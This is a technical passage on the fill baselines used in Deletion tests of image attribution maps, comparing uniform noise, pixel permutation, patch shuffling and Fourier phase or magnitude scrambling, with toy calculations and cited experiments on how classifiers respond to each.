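Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while gravel has many high ones. Noise has equal energy at every frequency on average. For n independent pixels with variance σ², each Fourier component except the mean has an expected squared magnitude of nσ². In natural photographs, the squared magnitude falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, so most of the energy is in broad shapes and gradual shading.

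How strongly a network's filters respond to noise depends on their scale. A filter that averages 7 by 7 pixels of uniform noise returns values with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.041, which is nearly flat grey. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour returns values with a standard deviation of 0.408. Neighbouring noise pixels differ on average by a third of the range from black to white, which is rare in photographs except at sharp edges.

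Even the example patch, which consists of one very sharp edge, has less fine texture than noise. Its pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.4, higher than that of uniform noise. But most pairs of adjacent pixels in the patch are identical, so the average difference between neighbours is only 0.133, compared with 0.333 in uniform noise. Replacing the patch with uniform noise removes the edge and more than doubles the average difference between neighbours.

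The toy classifier works like a coarse filter, so uniform noise affects it little. Patches of pure uniform noise score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.144. Unclipped normal noise raises the standard deviation to 0.5, and about one patch in eighteen scores higher than the intact patch, which scores 0.8.

Such accidents are less likely in larger images because a region covering the same share of the image averages over more pixels. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a square one-eighth as wide contains 28 by 28 pixels, and its average under uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.010. In an image 32 pixels wide, the equivalent square contains 4 by 4 pixels, and the standard deviation is 0.072. The same noise is therefore much coarser relative to the objects in a small image.

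In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) replaced single pixels in CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, with uniform random colours. They chose noise to destroy both the pixel's value and its correlation with surrounding pixels. Breaking that correlation also makes a noise fill look unnatural. Gevaert and colleagues warn that replacing pixels can introduce high-frequency artefacts, which may take the image outside the model's normal data and produce arbitrary outputs.

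### Averaging over draws

The Deletion score varies from one draw of noise to the next. For the toy classifier with uniform noise, the score's standard deviation across draws is 0.087 for either map, so reaching a standard error of 0.02 takes about 19 draws. The same precision takes 53 draws with a random single colour, about 36 with clipped normal noise and about 228 with unclipped normal noise. These figures assume that each replaced pixel keeps its noise value for the rest of the test.

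A real network may need more or fewer draws than this, because its response is not linear and its images are larger. As with random colours, a pilot run on a few images will show how much the score varies.

Comparing attribution methods takes fewer noise draws if every method is tested with the same noise images. In the toy example, the difference between the two maps' scores has a standard deviation of 0.123 when each map gets its own noise and 0.072 when they share it, so sharing cuts the number of draws needed to about a third. The evaluator should average the scores rather than the noise images, because averaging the images first produces flat grey.

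Each extra noise draw requires recomputing the whole curve. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels with uniform noise, one after another, and repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of randomness. For 5,040 images, this takes about 5 million passes through the network per attribution method. They reported that two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation. Current hardware is far faster, but ten draws still require ten times as much computation as one single-colour test.

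Random starting images also increase the computation Integrated Gradients needs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 samples per map and found that averaging over a distribution of starting images converged more slowly than using one fixed image.

Averaging over noise draws removes only the differences between them. Every noise image has the same strong fine texture, so if that texture raises a network's score for some class, the bias will remain even after a thousand draws.

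### The case for noise as a neutral fill, and the evidence against it

Samek and colleagues chose noise because they did not want the test to depend on one specialised way of removing information. They consider a region highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the classifier's score. Noise seems to fit this definition because every possible fill has some chance of appearing.

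In practice, though, the draws look nearly alike. The average brightness of a 9 by 9 region of uniform noise falls between 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of draws, and a smooth surface or recognisable shape essentially never appears. Repeating the test ten times therefore produces ten similar patches of grey static, which cover only a narrow range of the arbitrary replacements that the argument requires.

Noise also performed well in later tests by Samek's group. According to Brunke and colleagues, uniform noise had the best average score across the dataset among the fills compared. But a fill scores well if it quickly lowers the classifier's output when the most relevant regions are replaced first. It could do this by removing the object or by adding unfamiliar texture that disrupts the classification, and the two effects can't be distinguished from the score.

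Another argument for noise is that it looks meaningless to people, but networks may respond to it differently. Morasso and colleagues point out that researchers have often judged neutrality by human perception, choosing black images or noise because people see nothing in them. Samek and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers constructed rainbow-coloured noise images that networks classified with high confidence. The researchers designed the images to get that result, so ordinary random noise need not have the same effect. But the images show that a picture can look like noise to people and still contain class evidence for a network.

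*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on noise-filled regions. Jain and colleagues removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50's predictions changed. With black patches, the predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". By the time a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions were largely unrelated to what remained. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, meaning that the model predicts from the pattern of replaced pixels instead of the remaining ones.

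They then repeated the experiment with other fills, including noise that gave every pixel a random colour. The results closely matched those for black. If noise were neutral, the network should have made better use of the remaining three quarters of the photograph. The similarity also suggests that much of the problem comes from the pattern of patches rather than the values that fill them.

Picard and colleagues showed pure baseline images to a ResNet50V2, which made confident predictions for some of them. This is a reason not to assume that any fill is neutral, but it is weaker evidence about noise in particular because the finding concerns the set of baselines as a whole.

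All these networks use designs from 2021 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to newer models. Anyone planning to use noise can test their network on a hundred pure noise images, with the same range, clipping and units as in the planned evaluation. If the same few classes repeatedly get high probability, noise is adding evidence for those classes. They can also fill random patches of photographs with noise, since a network can give no class a high probability on pure noise and still misclassify a photograph with patches of it.

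## Permutation baselines: shuffling pixels across the image or nearby

A permutation baseline fills the removed region with randomly ordered pixels from the whole image (global permutation) or from a limited area of it (local permutation).

### What the definitions leave open

Picard and colleagues define each version in one line. Their global version "randomly shuffles the target pixels throughout the entire image", which an evaluator could implement in at least three ways. The choice affects the toy classifier's scores on the four-by-four patch, with 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right.

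- The code can shuffle a copy of the whole image and write its values into the removed positions. Each new value then averages 0.5, the patch's mean, and both attribution maps average 0.375 on Deletion, as they do with a grey fill.
- The code can shuffle the removed pixels among themselves. For the first eight steps of the left-first map, this only swaps one 0.9 for another, so the score stays at 0.8 until the map reaches the right half. Both maps then average 0.530.
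- Each removed pixel can trade places with a pixel drawn from anywhere in the image. This also changes pixels that the map has not yet selected. The first step lowers the score by 0.1 on average, twice as much as copying does.

The definition also doesn't specify whether the three colour channels move together. Pixels keep their colours if they do, but shuffling each channel separately can create new ones. For example, separate shuffling turns an image that is half pure red and half pure green about a quarter black and a quarter yellow. The definition doesn't give the window size for local permutation either. Anyone comparing results with those of Picard and colleagues would need to take these settings from their released code.

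The rest of this section assumes that the evaluator copies values from a shuffled image and moves the channels together.

### What a global shuffle keeps

A global shuffle of the example patch might look like this:

```
0.1  0.9  0.9  0.9
0.9  0.1  0.1  0.1
0.9  0.9  0.1  0.9
0.1  0.9  0.1  0.1
```

The patch still has eight bright and eight dark pixels. Its mean is still 0.5 and its standard deviation, a common measure of contrast, is still 0.4. In a colour photograph, the shuffle also preserves the colour histogram, which is the number of pixels of each colour. These quantities match the original exactly only once Deletion has replaced the whole image. Before then, the fill is a random sample of the image's colours.

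Shuffling pixels destroys edges, shapes and texture because it discards position. Eight bright and eight dark pixels have 12,870 possible arrangements, so a shuffle restores the original edge with a probability of 1 in 12,870. In a photograph with 50,176 pixels, the chance of recovering anything like the original arrangement is negligible. But the shuffled patch still narrows down what the original could have been, because it keeps the same number of pixels of each shade. Two greys can fill sixteen positions in 65,536 ways, and only 12,870 of those have eight pixels of each grey. A fill of zeros rules out none of the 65,536.

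Shuffling gives an image a harsh texture. After a global shuffle, adjacent pixels in the example patch differ by 0.427 on average, more than in the intact patch (0.133) or in uniform noise (0.333). The toy classifier scores a fully shuffled patch at 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.207 between shuffles. For the left-first map, estimating Deletion with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 32 shuffles, compared with 19 draws of uniform noise.

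Global permutation can fail to remove an image's dominant colour, much as a single-colour baseline fails to remove content of its own colour. If 80% of a photograph is blue sky, about 80% of the replaced sky pixels receive another sky pixel. The region stays mostly blue, with specks of other colours, and the output of a classifier that relies on blue may hardly change.

### How window size limits local permutation

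Local permutation divides the image into windows and shuffles the pixels inside each one. Every window keeps its histogram and average colour, so averaging each window produces the same mosaic from the shuffled image as from the original. Local permutation always keeps at least as much information as global permutation, because the histograms of the windows add up to the histogram of the image.

On the example patch, windows of two by two pixels can change nothing at all. If they line up with the edge, each window holds four equal values, and the score stays at 0.8. If the windows start one column further over, the middle ones contain both values:

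```
0.9  0.1  0.9  0.1
0.9  0.9  0.1  0.1
0.9  0.9  0.9  0.1
0.9  0.1  0.1  0.1
```

The edge is now ragged, but the left is still clearly brighter than the right, and the score is 0.4. Similarly, local shuffling in a photograph leaves smooth areas looking the same and turns an outline into a speckled band about as wide as one window.

The window size determines the resolution of the mosaic that remains after shuffling. The table shows this for an image 224 pixels wide containing an object 112 pixels wide.

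| Window width in pixels | Mosaic that survives | Windows across the object |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 × 32 | 16 |
| 14 | 16 × 16 | 8 |
| 28 | 8 × 8 | 4 |
| 56 | 4 × 4 | 2 |
| 112 | 2 × 2 | 1 |
| 224 (global) | 1 × 1 | The window covers the whole image |

The 32 by 32 mosaic left by a 7-pixel window is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) trained a convolutional network that sorted such photographs into ten classes with 88.9% accuracy. A 7-pixel window therefore leaves enough information to distinguish classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. At 56 pixels, little survives beyond the rough layout of colours, such as blue above green. An ordinary classifier may make poor use of the mosaic because it has not learned to interpret shuffled pixels, but its errors would not show that the content had been removed.

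Some algorithms have no fixed windows. Ivan goes through the image row by row and swaps each pixel with a random one within a distance D. A pixel can move several times and end up further away than D, so local averages are preserved only approximately. *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2020) uses square neighbourhoods with a new random order each time. It aims to hide training images while keeping them useful for training, and avoids global shuffling as too destructive. Locally shuffled images are still useful for training, which suggests that local shuffling is a poor way to remove content.

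### Networks trained on shuffled pixels

Several experiments report surprisingly high accuracy on shuffled pixels, but they used one fixed shuffle for every image. Ivan trained and tested networks this way on three datasets:

| Dataset | Convolutional network, normal images | Convolutional network, shuffled | Fully connected network, normal images | Fully connected network, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
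| MNIST digits | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

A network can learn to classify images under a fixed shuffle because each pixel always moves to the same new position. The fully connected network has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels, so it loses almost no accuracy. The 57.3% therefore doesn't show how well a network can classify photographs from their colours alone. A permutation baseline instead uses a new shuffle for each image, and the classifier has never trained on any of them.

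*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports a similar experiment on ImageNet with a vision transformer, again using a fixed shuffle in both training and testing. Accuracy was 82.8% on intact images and 80.5% after 10,000 swaps, which move about 40% of the pixels. It fell to 57.6% after 25,000 swaps, when nearly every pixel had moved. For the same number of swaps, accuracy was lower when pixels could move farther. This fits the argument about window size, although a network that had not trained on the shuffle would probably do much worse at every distance.

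### Shuffling patches keeps the texture

Many papers on "shuffled images" move whole patches instead of pixels. A patch shuffle rearranges the pieces but keeps the pixels inside each one in order, which is nearly the opposite of local permutation, where pixels are shuffled within fixed windows. If an evaluator cuts the example patch into four two-by-two pieces and shuffles those, only six results are possible, and the original edge returns one time in six.

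Fur, feathers and printed letters in photographs survive inside the shuffled pieces. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured this on 800 ImageNet photographs cut into a six-by-six grid. Their texture score, which combines local variance with fine detail, stayed at 1.000 relative to the original. Their shape score, based on whether edges match the original, fell to 0.176.

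Classifiers can recognize many images from such pieces alone. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets, which calculate class scores for each small patch separately and then average them over the image, so the order of the patches doesn't affect the result. The correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6% of images with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and for 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels.

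The patches that BagNets relied on help explain this. BagNets recognised book jackets mainly by the text on the cover. They could often identify a tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to pose for photos holding one up. A pixel shuffle would destroy the letters and the fingers but keep the green colour.

Vision transformers tolerate patch shuffling especially well because they process an image as a set of patches. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shuffled ImageNet images on grids of different sizes and found that transformers lost less accuracy than convolutional networks. The transformers' accuracy was highest when the grid matched their patches, because the shuffle then left the content of every patch intact.

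Qin, Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer only on patch-shuffled images in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021). It still classified 79.1% of normal ImageNet photographs correctly, about 5 percentage points below the same model trained normally. Transformers trained normally also gave confident, correct answers for shuffled images that people would struggle to recognise.

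In the later study, Burgert and colleagues tested people as well as networks. Twenty participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 broad categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on intact images. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional design, DeiT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained on images paired with captions.

| | 3 × 3 grid (pieces about 75 pixels wide) | 6 × 6 grid (pieces about 37 pixels wide) |
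|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 |
| DeiT | 0.938 | 0.730 |
| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 |

The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in their training, but one keeps more than twice as much accuracy as the other on the finer grid. How well a patch shuffle removes content therefore depends on a network's training as well as its architecture. These accuracies are probably higher than they would be for most images, because Burgert and colleagues mainly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy on the finer grid was only 0.24.

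Some of the accuracy lost to shuffling can come from the seams between pieces rather than from the lost arrangement. As a control, Burgert and colleagues pasted the two-pixel-wide borders from a shuffled image onto the intact original. With an eight-by-eight grid, the borders alone reduced the accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 to 0.540, while the full shuffle reduced it to 0.069. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, accuracy was 0.554 with the borders and 0.344 with the full shuffle.

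### When colour gives the class away

None of the patch experiments tests a network on a colour histogram alone. The closest test, in Burgert and colleagues, combined patch shuffling with a filter that smooths away texture, leaving mostly colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then adapted to several standard photo datasets lost almost all its accuracy. So a global shuffle probably removes most of the evidence that an ordinary classifier uses in photographs of everyday objects.

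The colours can still be informative to a network that has learned to use them. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) trained separate networks for shape, texture and colour. The colour network scored 82% on 17 ImageNet classes chosen because colour seemed to define them, and 71% on 12 classes chosen for their shape, such as vehicles. Guessing among those 12 would give about 8%. Backgrounds may explain some of this, since ships usually come with blue water and cars with grey roads.

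The two results are compatible. The colour network shows that information about the original survives in the colours, while the ResNet-50 shows that a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may get little class evidence from it. Only that class evidence affects a Deletion curve. An evaluator can check how much class evidence remains by shuffling all the pixels in each test image, using a new order for each image, and measuring the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy well above chance means that the fill is helping to identify the class.

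Fruit and flowers are obvious cases to check. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) cites experiments in which colour helped people recognise natural objects such as fruits but made little difference for man-made ones such as aeroplanes. A network that Burgert and colleagues trained from scratch on 102 kinds of flower kept comparatively high accuracy even under heavy patch shuffling, probably by using colour and texture.

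Medical images may be the worst case for permutation. Burgert and colleagues found that converting images to greyscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of their medical datasets, which included blood cells, stained tissue and skin lesions. If a stain's colour indicates the diagnosis, shuffling the pixels leaves that evidence in the image. Satellite photographs have a similar problem, because colour often corresponds to land cover such as forest or water. The greyscale results don't prove that colour alone is enough to classify images in either field, but they are a good reason to check before using permutation there.

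Close-ups are also risky, because the object supplies nearly all the colours in the histogram. A shuffled close-up of guacamole is green speckle, which still looks similar to guacamole. Burgert and colleagues list guacamole among the classes that patch shuffling affects unusually little, along with corn, zebras and stone walls. Brendel and Bethge describe a photograph that both a BagNet and an ordinary network misclassified, in which a green blanket had a guacamole-like texture.

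## Fourier baselines: scrambling magnitude or phase

Shuffling an image's pixels keeps its colours but destroys its texture. The last two baselines that Picard and colleagues tested alter the waves that add up to the image. Phase scrambling shifts the waves but keeps their strengths, which removes the objects but leaves much of the texture. Magnitude scrambling keeps the waves in place but reassigns their strengths, and the outlines of objects can survive.

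### An image as a sum of waves

The Fourier transform describes a greyscale image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each wave has a direction, a frequency (how many cycles fit across the image), a magnitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where the bright stripes lie). For an image I with W columns and H rows, the wave with u cycles across and v cycles down has the coefficient

F(u, v) = Σ I(x, y) × e^(−2πi(ux/W + vy/H))

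where the sum runs over all pixels. The coefficient is a complex number. Its length is the magnitude and its angle is the phase. Adding all the waves back together returns the original image exactly. There are as many coefficients as pixels, so an image 224 pixels on a side has 50,176.

The coefficient with u = v = 0 has no stripes. It equals the sum of all pixel values and sets the image's average brightness. Nearly all the others come in mirrored pairs, (u, v) and (−u, −v), with equal magnitudes and opposite phases. Each pair makes one visible wave. If an edit breaks this symmetry, the waves add up to complex numbers, which are not valid pixel values.

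One row of the example patch, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, has four coefficients, with magnitudes 2, 1.13, 0 and 1.13. The 2 is the sum of the four pixels. The two values of 1.13 form a mirrored pair with phases of −45° and 45°, which makes a wave with one cycle across the row. The 0 belongs to the finest possible wave, which alternates from pixel to pixel and is absent here. If the pixels are numbered from 0 to 3, pixel n has the value

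0.5 + 0.566 × cos(90° × n − 45°)

Changing the phase from −45° to 0° shifts the wave half a pixel to the left and gives 1.07, 0.5, −0.07, 0.5. The sharp edge becomes a gradual fall and rise, and two values lie outside the valid range, although the magnitudes are unchanged.

The table shows this change and three others, with the toy classifier's score for each. The score is the left half's average minus the right half's.

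| Change to the row | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 |
| First wave's phase set to 0° | 1.07, 0.5, −0.07, 0.5 | 0.57 |
| The pair's two phases exchanged | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0 |
| Magnitudes reordered to 0, 1.13, 2, 1.13 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.1, −0.9 | 0.8 |
| Magnitudes reordered to 1.13, 2, 0, 1.13 | 0.84, 0.84, −0.27, −0.27 | 1.11 |

The last change breaks the symmetry of the pair, so the table shows the real part of the result. In the row above, the finest wave had no phase because its magnitude was zero, so the calculation uses 0°.

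### What phase scrambling keeps

Phase scrambling leaves an image's power spectrum (its squared Fourier magnitudes) unchanged, so it preserves the visible properties that depend only on that spectrum. These include contrast and the dominant direction of stripes. For example, a scrambled picket fence still has vertical streaks. The coarseness of the texture also survives, because the balance between broad and fine waves stays the same.

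Phase scrambling destroys edges, because an edge appears where many waves of different frequencies rise at the same place, and random phases break that alignment. Uelwer, Hoffmann and Harmeling (2021), in *Non-Iterative Phase Retrieval With Cascaded Neural Networks*, show an image with its phases replaced by random ones and describe it as completely destroyed. Phase scrambling also changes the colour histogram, which a pixel shuffle keeps. Adding many waves with random phases tends to give a bell-shaped spread of values around the mean, even if the original was mostly black and white.

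Phase scrambling works poorly on uniform textures. Gravel and sand have few long edges, so a phase-scrambled photograph of gravel can still look a lot like gravel. If a classifier identifies gravel by its coarseness and contrast, replacing the gravel with this fill may barely change the score.

The example patch contains only one wave, so new phases only slide the vertical edge sideways. Depending on where the edge lands, a fully replaced patch scores anything from −0.8 to 0.8, with an average of 0. The deletion score averages 0.375 for both attribution maps, as it does with a grey fill, but a single draw can give any score between about −0.05 and 0.80. Reaching a standard error of 0.02 takes about 226 draws, compared with 19 for uniform noise.

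A photograph contains thousands of waves, so its score should vary much less than this. The score will probably still vary more between draws than with pixel noise of equal contrast, because broad waves hold most of a photograph's contrast, and scrambling their phases produces large light and dark blobs. A blob can cover an object-sized region, whereas pixel noise nearly cancels out over the same area.

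### Phases carry the outlines

The evidence that outlines depend on phases comes from signal processing, where Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) rebuilt a picture from its phases alone, giving every wave the same magnitude. Such pictures often look like the original with only the fine detail left, under a layer of noise. Keeping only the magnitudes and setting every phase to zero produces a small bright spot on a dark background, because zero phases line up all the waves at one point. Phase scrambling produces no such spot, because its random phases spread the waves over the whole image.

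Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, combined the phases of one photograph with the magnitudes of another, and then did the reverse. Both results resembled the photograph that supplied the phases. When they combined a photograph's phases with the average magnitudes of five largely unrelated images, the picture remained recognisable and looked somewhat more natural than the version with all magnitudes set equal.

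There are several informal reasons why an image rebuilt from its phases alone can remain recognizable. Moving an object changes only the phases, so the phases must record its position. Giving every wave the same magnitude strengthens the fine waves relative to the broad ones, which sharpens edges without moving them. But rebuilding from phases alone works only if the original magnitudes vary fairly smoothly with frequency. In a recording of a steady vowel, a few strong resonances identify the sound, and the rebuilt version loses them. A regular texture such as a brick wall may behave more like the vowel than like an ordinary photograph, since its pattern comes from a few strong waves.

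### Swapped magnitudes and permuted magnitudes

These experiments do not directly test magnitude scrambling, because the swap uses magnitudes from another photograph, which also have the normal fall-off from broad waves to fine ones. Randomly permuting the magnitudes destroys this fall-off. A fine wave is then as likely to be strong as a broad one, so the fill is much grainier than a photograph.

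When the magnitudes are rearranged, the outlines should still be partly visible through the grain. Each rearranged magnitude is the average magnitude plus a random deviation. The average magnitude combined with the original phases gives the phase-only picture that Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues described, and the deviations add noise. If the magnitudes fall in inverse proportion to frequency, as they roughly do in photographs, the phase-only picture accounts for about a third of the variance of the pixel values in an image 224 pixels wide. This assumes the average-brightness term stays in place.

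Uelwer and colleagues tested something closer to magnitude scrambling by combining an image's original phases with random magnitudes. They saw only cloud-like artefacts over an otherwise intact picture. However, they drew the magnitudes from a truncated normal distribution, which has few extreme values, whereas permutation reuses the photograph's own magnitudes, some of which are far larger than the rest.

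The closest match to the baseline is an example that Oppenheim and Lim took from X-ray crystallography. It combined the correct phases of a crystal structure with a random permutation of its true magnitudes, and they present it as further evidence for the importance of phase. But a map of atoms consists of small isolated peaks, so its spectrum is much flatter than a photograph's. In the extreme case of one bright pixel on a black background, all the magnitudes are equal, so permuting them changes nothing. The crystal example therefore probably makes magnitude scrambling look less damaging than it would be on a photograph.

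### What happens to the average brightness

The average-brightness term is by far the largest coefficient in most photographs. An image's energy, meaning the sum of its squared pixel values, is proportional to the sum of its squared magnitudes. If the pixel values have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the share of the energy in the brightness term is

0.45² / (0.45² + 0.25²) = 0.2025 / 0.265 = 76%

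In an image 224 pixels wide, this term is about 400 times as large as the root-mean-square of the other magnitudes. If code permutes all 50,176 magnitudes freely, it almost always assigns this value to another wave. That wave becomes a strong stripe pattern across the whole image, and the average brightness falls to nearly zero.

The strength of the stripes depends on how the code permutes the coefficients. If it permutes the full set and keeps the real part of the result, the stripes swing between −0.45 and 0.45 and still hold more than 60% of the energy. Some software stores only one member of each mirrored pair, because the other is redundant. Permuting this half-sized set usually doubles the swing, to between −0.9 and 0.9. Code that preserves the symmetry by exchanging whole pairs can put the brightness term in only four places if the image has even dimensions. Three of them produce the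 finest possible pattern of columns, rows or checks, as in the row 0.9, −0.1, 0.1, −0.9.

Clipping the pixel values to the valid range then turns roughly half the image black. A classifier given this fill may respond mainly to the stripes, which carry hardly any of the original image's content. Leaving the brightness term in place and permuting only the others avoids the problem. The one-line definition in Picard and colleagues' list doesn't specify whether they did this.

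With the single row, the scrambled fill hardly lowers the toy classifier's score on average. Over all possible arrangements of the four magnitudes, the score averages 0.75, compared with the original 0.8, and ranges from 0.40 to 1.11. A two-dimensional scramble of the whole patch averages 0.19, because 13 of its 16 magnitudes are zero and the strong ones usually move to waves that had no phase. A photograph has few exact zeros, so in this respect the single row is a better guide to how scrambling affects photographs.

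### Recovering outlines from a magnitude-scrambled image

A magnitude-scrambled image that replaces the whole photograph keeps far more information about it than its appearance suggests. Even when the image is hard to recognise, its Fourier transform still contains the photograph's phases, unless clipping has altered them or a wave has a magnitude of zero. Combining those phases with average magnitudes from unrelated photographs, as Oppenheim and Lim did, should produce a recognisable picture without any other information about the original.

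Exact recovery is harder. *Signal Reconstruction from Phase* (Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim, 1980) derived conditions under which a signal's phases determine it uniquely, and similar conditions for magnitudes. Oppenheim and Lim used an iterative algorithm based on the phase conditions to rebuild a 128 by 128 pixel image, which was visually indistinguishable from the original after 50 rounds. But the theory behind the algorithm requires phases from the transform of an image padded with zeros to twice its width and height. A scrambled image at the normal size provides only a quarter as many coefficients.

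### Whether classifiers follow the phases

People recognise the image that supplied the phases, but many classifiers don't. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) combines the phases of a revolver image with the magnitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image. People could still see a revolver, but a convolutional network classified the result as a jigsaw puzzle. The paper shows similar reversals on small photographs from CIFAR-10. These are selected examples, so they show that a network can classify an image by its magnitudes, but not how often this happens.

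Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, exchanged phases between images in a set of 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested more than 150 models on the results. More accurate models classified the images by their phases more often, and transformers seemed to do so more than convolutional networks. The best model reached about half of human performance. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current classifiers may rely on phase more.

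Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, ran the swap both on raw pixels and inside trained networks, using 2,488 pairs of images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The two images in each pair showed different classes. On raw pixels, the swap moved the prediction to the class of the phase image only about 14% of the time. Some of the remaining predictions may have gone to a third class rather than to the class of the magnitude image.

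Swapping the phases or signs of the values that one layer passes to the next inside the networks had a far larger effect. By the last block, the prediction followed the image that supplied the phases or signs in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the network. In two small networks trained for the study, randomising the phases reduced accuracy to about 2%, but replacing each image's magnitudes with an average left accuracy near the normal 78%.

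These internal results don't predict the effect of a Fourier baseline. A baseline changes only pixels, and the internal "phase" is often a different quantity. In the vision transformer and the ResNet-50, the main test exchanged the plus and minus signs of internal values, without a Fourier transform. A network may store class identity in those signs and still fail to extract it from an image with unfamiliar magnitudes. The 14% is the relevant result for choosing a baseline, though it comes from swapped magnitudes. Permuted magnitudes look less like those of any photograph, so predictions will probably follow the phases even less often.

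Magnitude scrambling can therefore remove most of the class evidence for an ordinary classifier while leaving outlines that a person can recognise. As with a heavy blur, a steep drop in the classifier's score would not mean the object is gone.

### Networks trained on altered spectra

Training can change how much a network relies on phases. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023), in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, trained several ResNet-50 networks on altered images and tested them on normal ones. "Swapped" images have the phases of one photograph and the magnitudes of another chosen at random.

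| Training images | Label used in training | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The image's own class | 94.1% |
| Phases only, equal magnitudes | Class of the phase image | 87.2% |
| Swapped | Class of the phase image | 92.7% |
| Swapped | Class of the magnitude image | 51.7% |
| Swapped | Both classes | 92.3% |

The second and third rows show that a network can learn nearly everything it needs from phases. This can be consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument that convolutional networks rely too much on magnitudes, because their examples come from a network with ordinary training, while Tan and colleagues measured what a network can learn from altered images. A Deletion test normally uses an ordinary classifier that has never seen a scrambled image, so Chen and colleagues' examples are closer to the conditions of that test.

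The distinction is less clear for networks trained on such images. To make networks more robust, Chen and colleagues propose training on images that combine the phase of one image with the magnitude of another, labelled by the image that supplied the phase. For one convolutional network, this cut the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 30.8% to 21.5%. A magnitude-scrambled fill should retain more usable class evidence for networks trained this way than for ordinary networks, so the same baseline would remove less. An evaluator comparing Deletion scores between two networks could mistake this for a difference in the quality of their attribution maps.

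### Category information in the magnitudes

Tan and colleagues interpret the 51.7% accuracy as a sign that networks struggle to learn from magnitudes. But it also suggests that phase scrambling, which keeps the magnitudes, can leave class information in an image. Tan and colleagues paired the images at random, so the phases gave no useful clue to the class of the magnitude image. The network must have learned enough from the magnitudes to classify about half of the normal test images correctly.

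Colour may explain part of this. Tan and colleagues transform the red, green and blue channels separately, so the three average-brightness terms together give the image's mean colour. A phase-scrambled fill that keeps those terms can leave a clue such as the blue of the sea, as a fill with the image mean can.

The direction of the stripes can be another clue. Buildings and streets have many horizontal and vertical edges, while the edges in a forest point in more varied directions. A power spectrum may therefore help separate man-made scenes from natural ones, even if it is too crude to tell a street from a highway. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people can use such information.

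Brain recordings show that scrambled pictures of objects can still produce responses that differ by category. In *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties in the Emergence of Category-Specific Patterns*, Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016) showed 20 people greyscale pictures of faces, bottles and houses for 400 milliseconds each. They recorded electrical activity at 64 points on the scalp and analysed the data from 19 participants. The scrambled versions came first, so that participants did not yet know which categories the study used.

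For globally phase-scrambled pictures, the three categories produced distinct patterns of activity from about 100 to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Coggan and colleagues also divided each picture into an 8 by 8 grid and scrambled the phases within each square, which keeps the rough layout. The patterns then stayed distinct for longer, from about 80 milliseconds until some point between 400 and 500 milliseconds. With intact pictures, they stayed distinct until at least 800 milliseconds, well after the picture had gone.

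The global result shows that the spectra of these pictures differed by category and that the visual system responded to the difference. It doesn't show that people could name the objects, and earlier work by the same group had found that the scrambling removed recognisable content. The pictures also make the task easier than ordinary photographs would. They covered only three categories, all on a plain grey background, so the spectrum came almost entirely from the object. In a photograph of a bottle on a cluttered table, most of the spectrum would come from the clutter.

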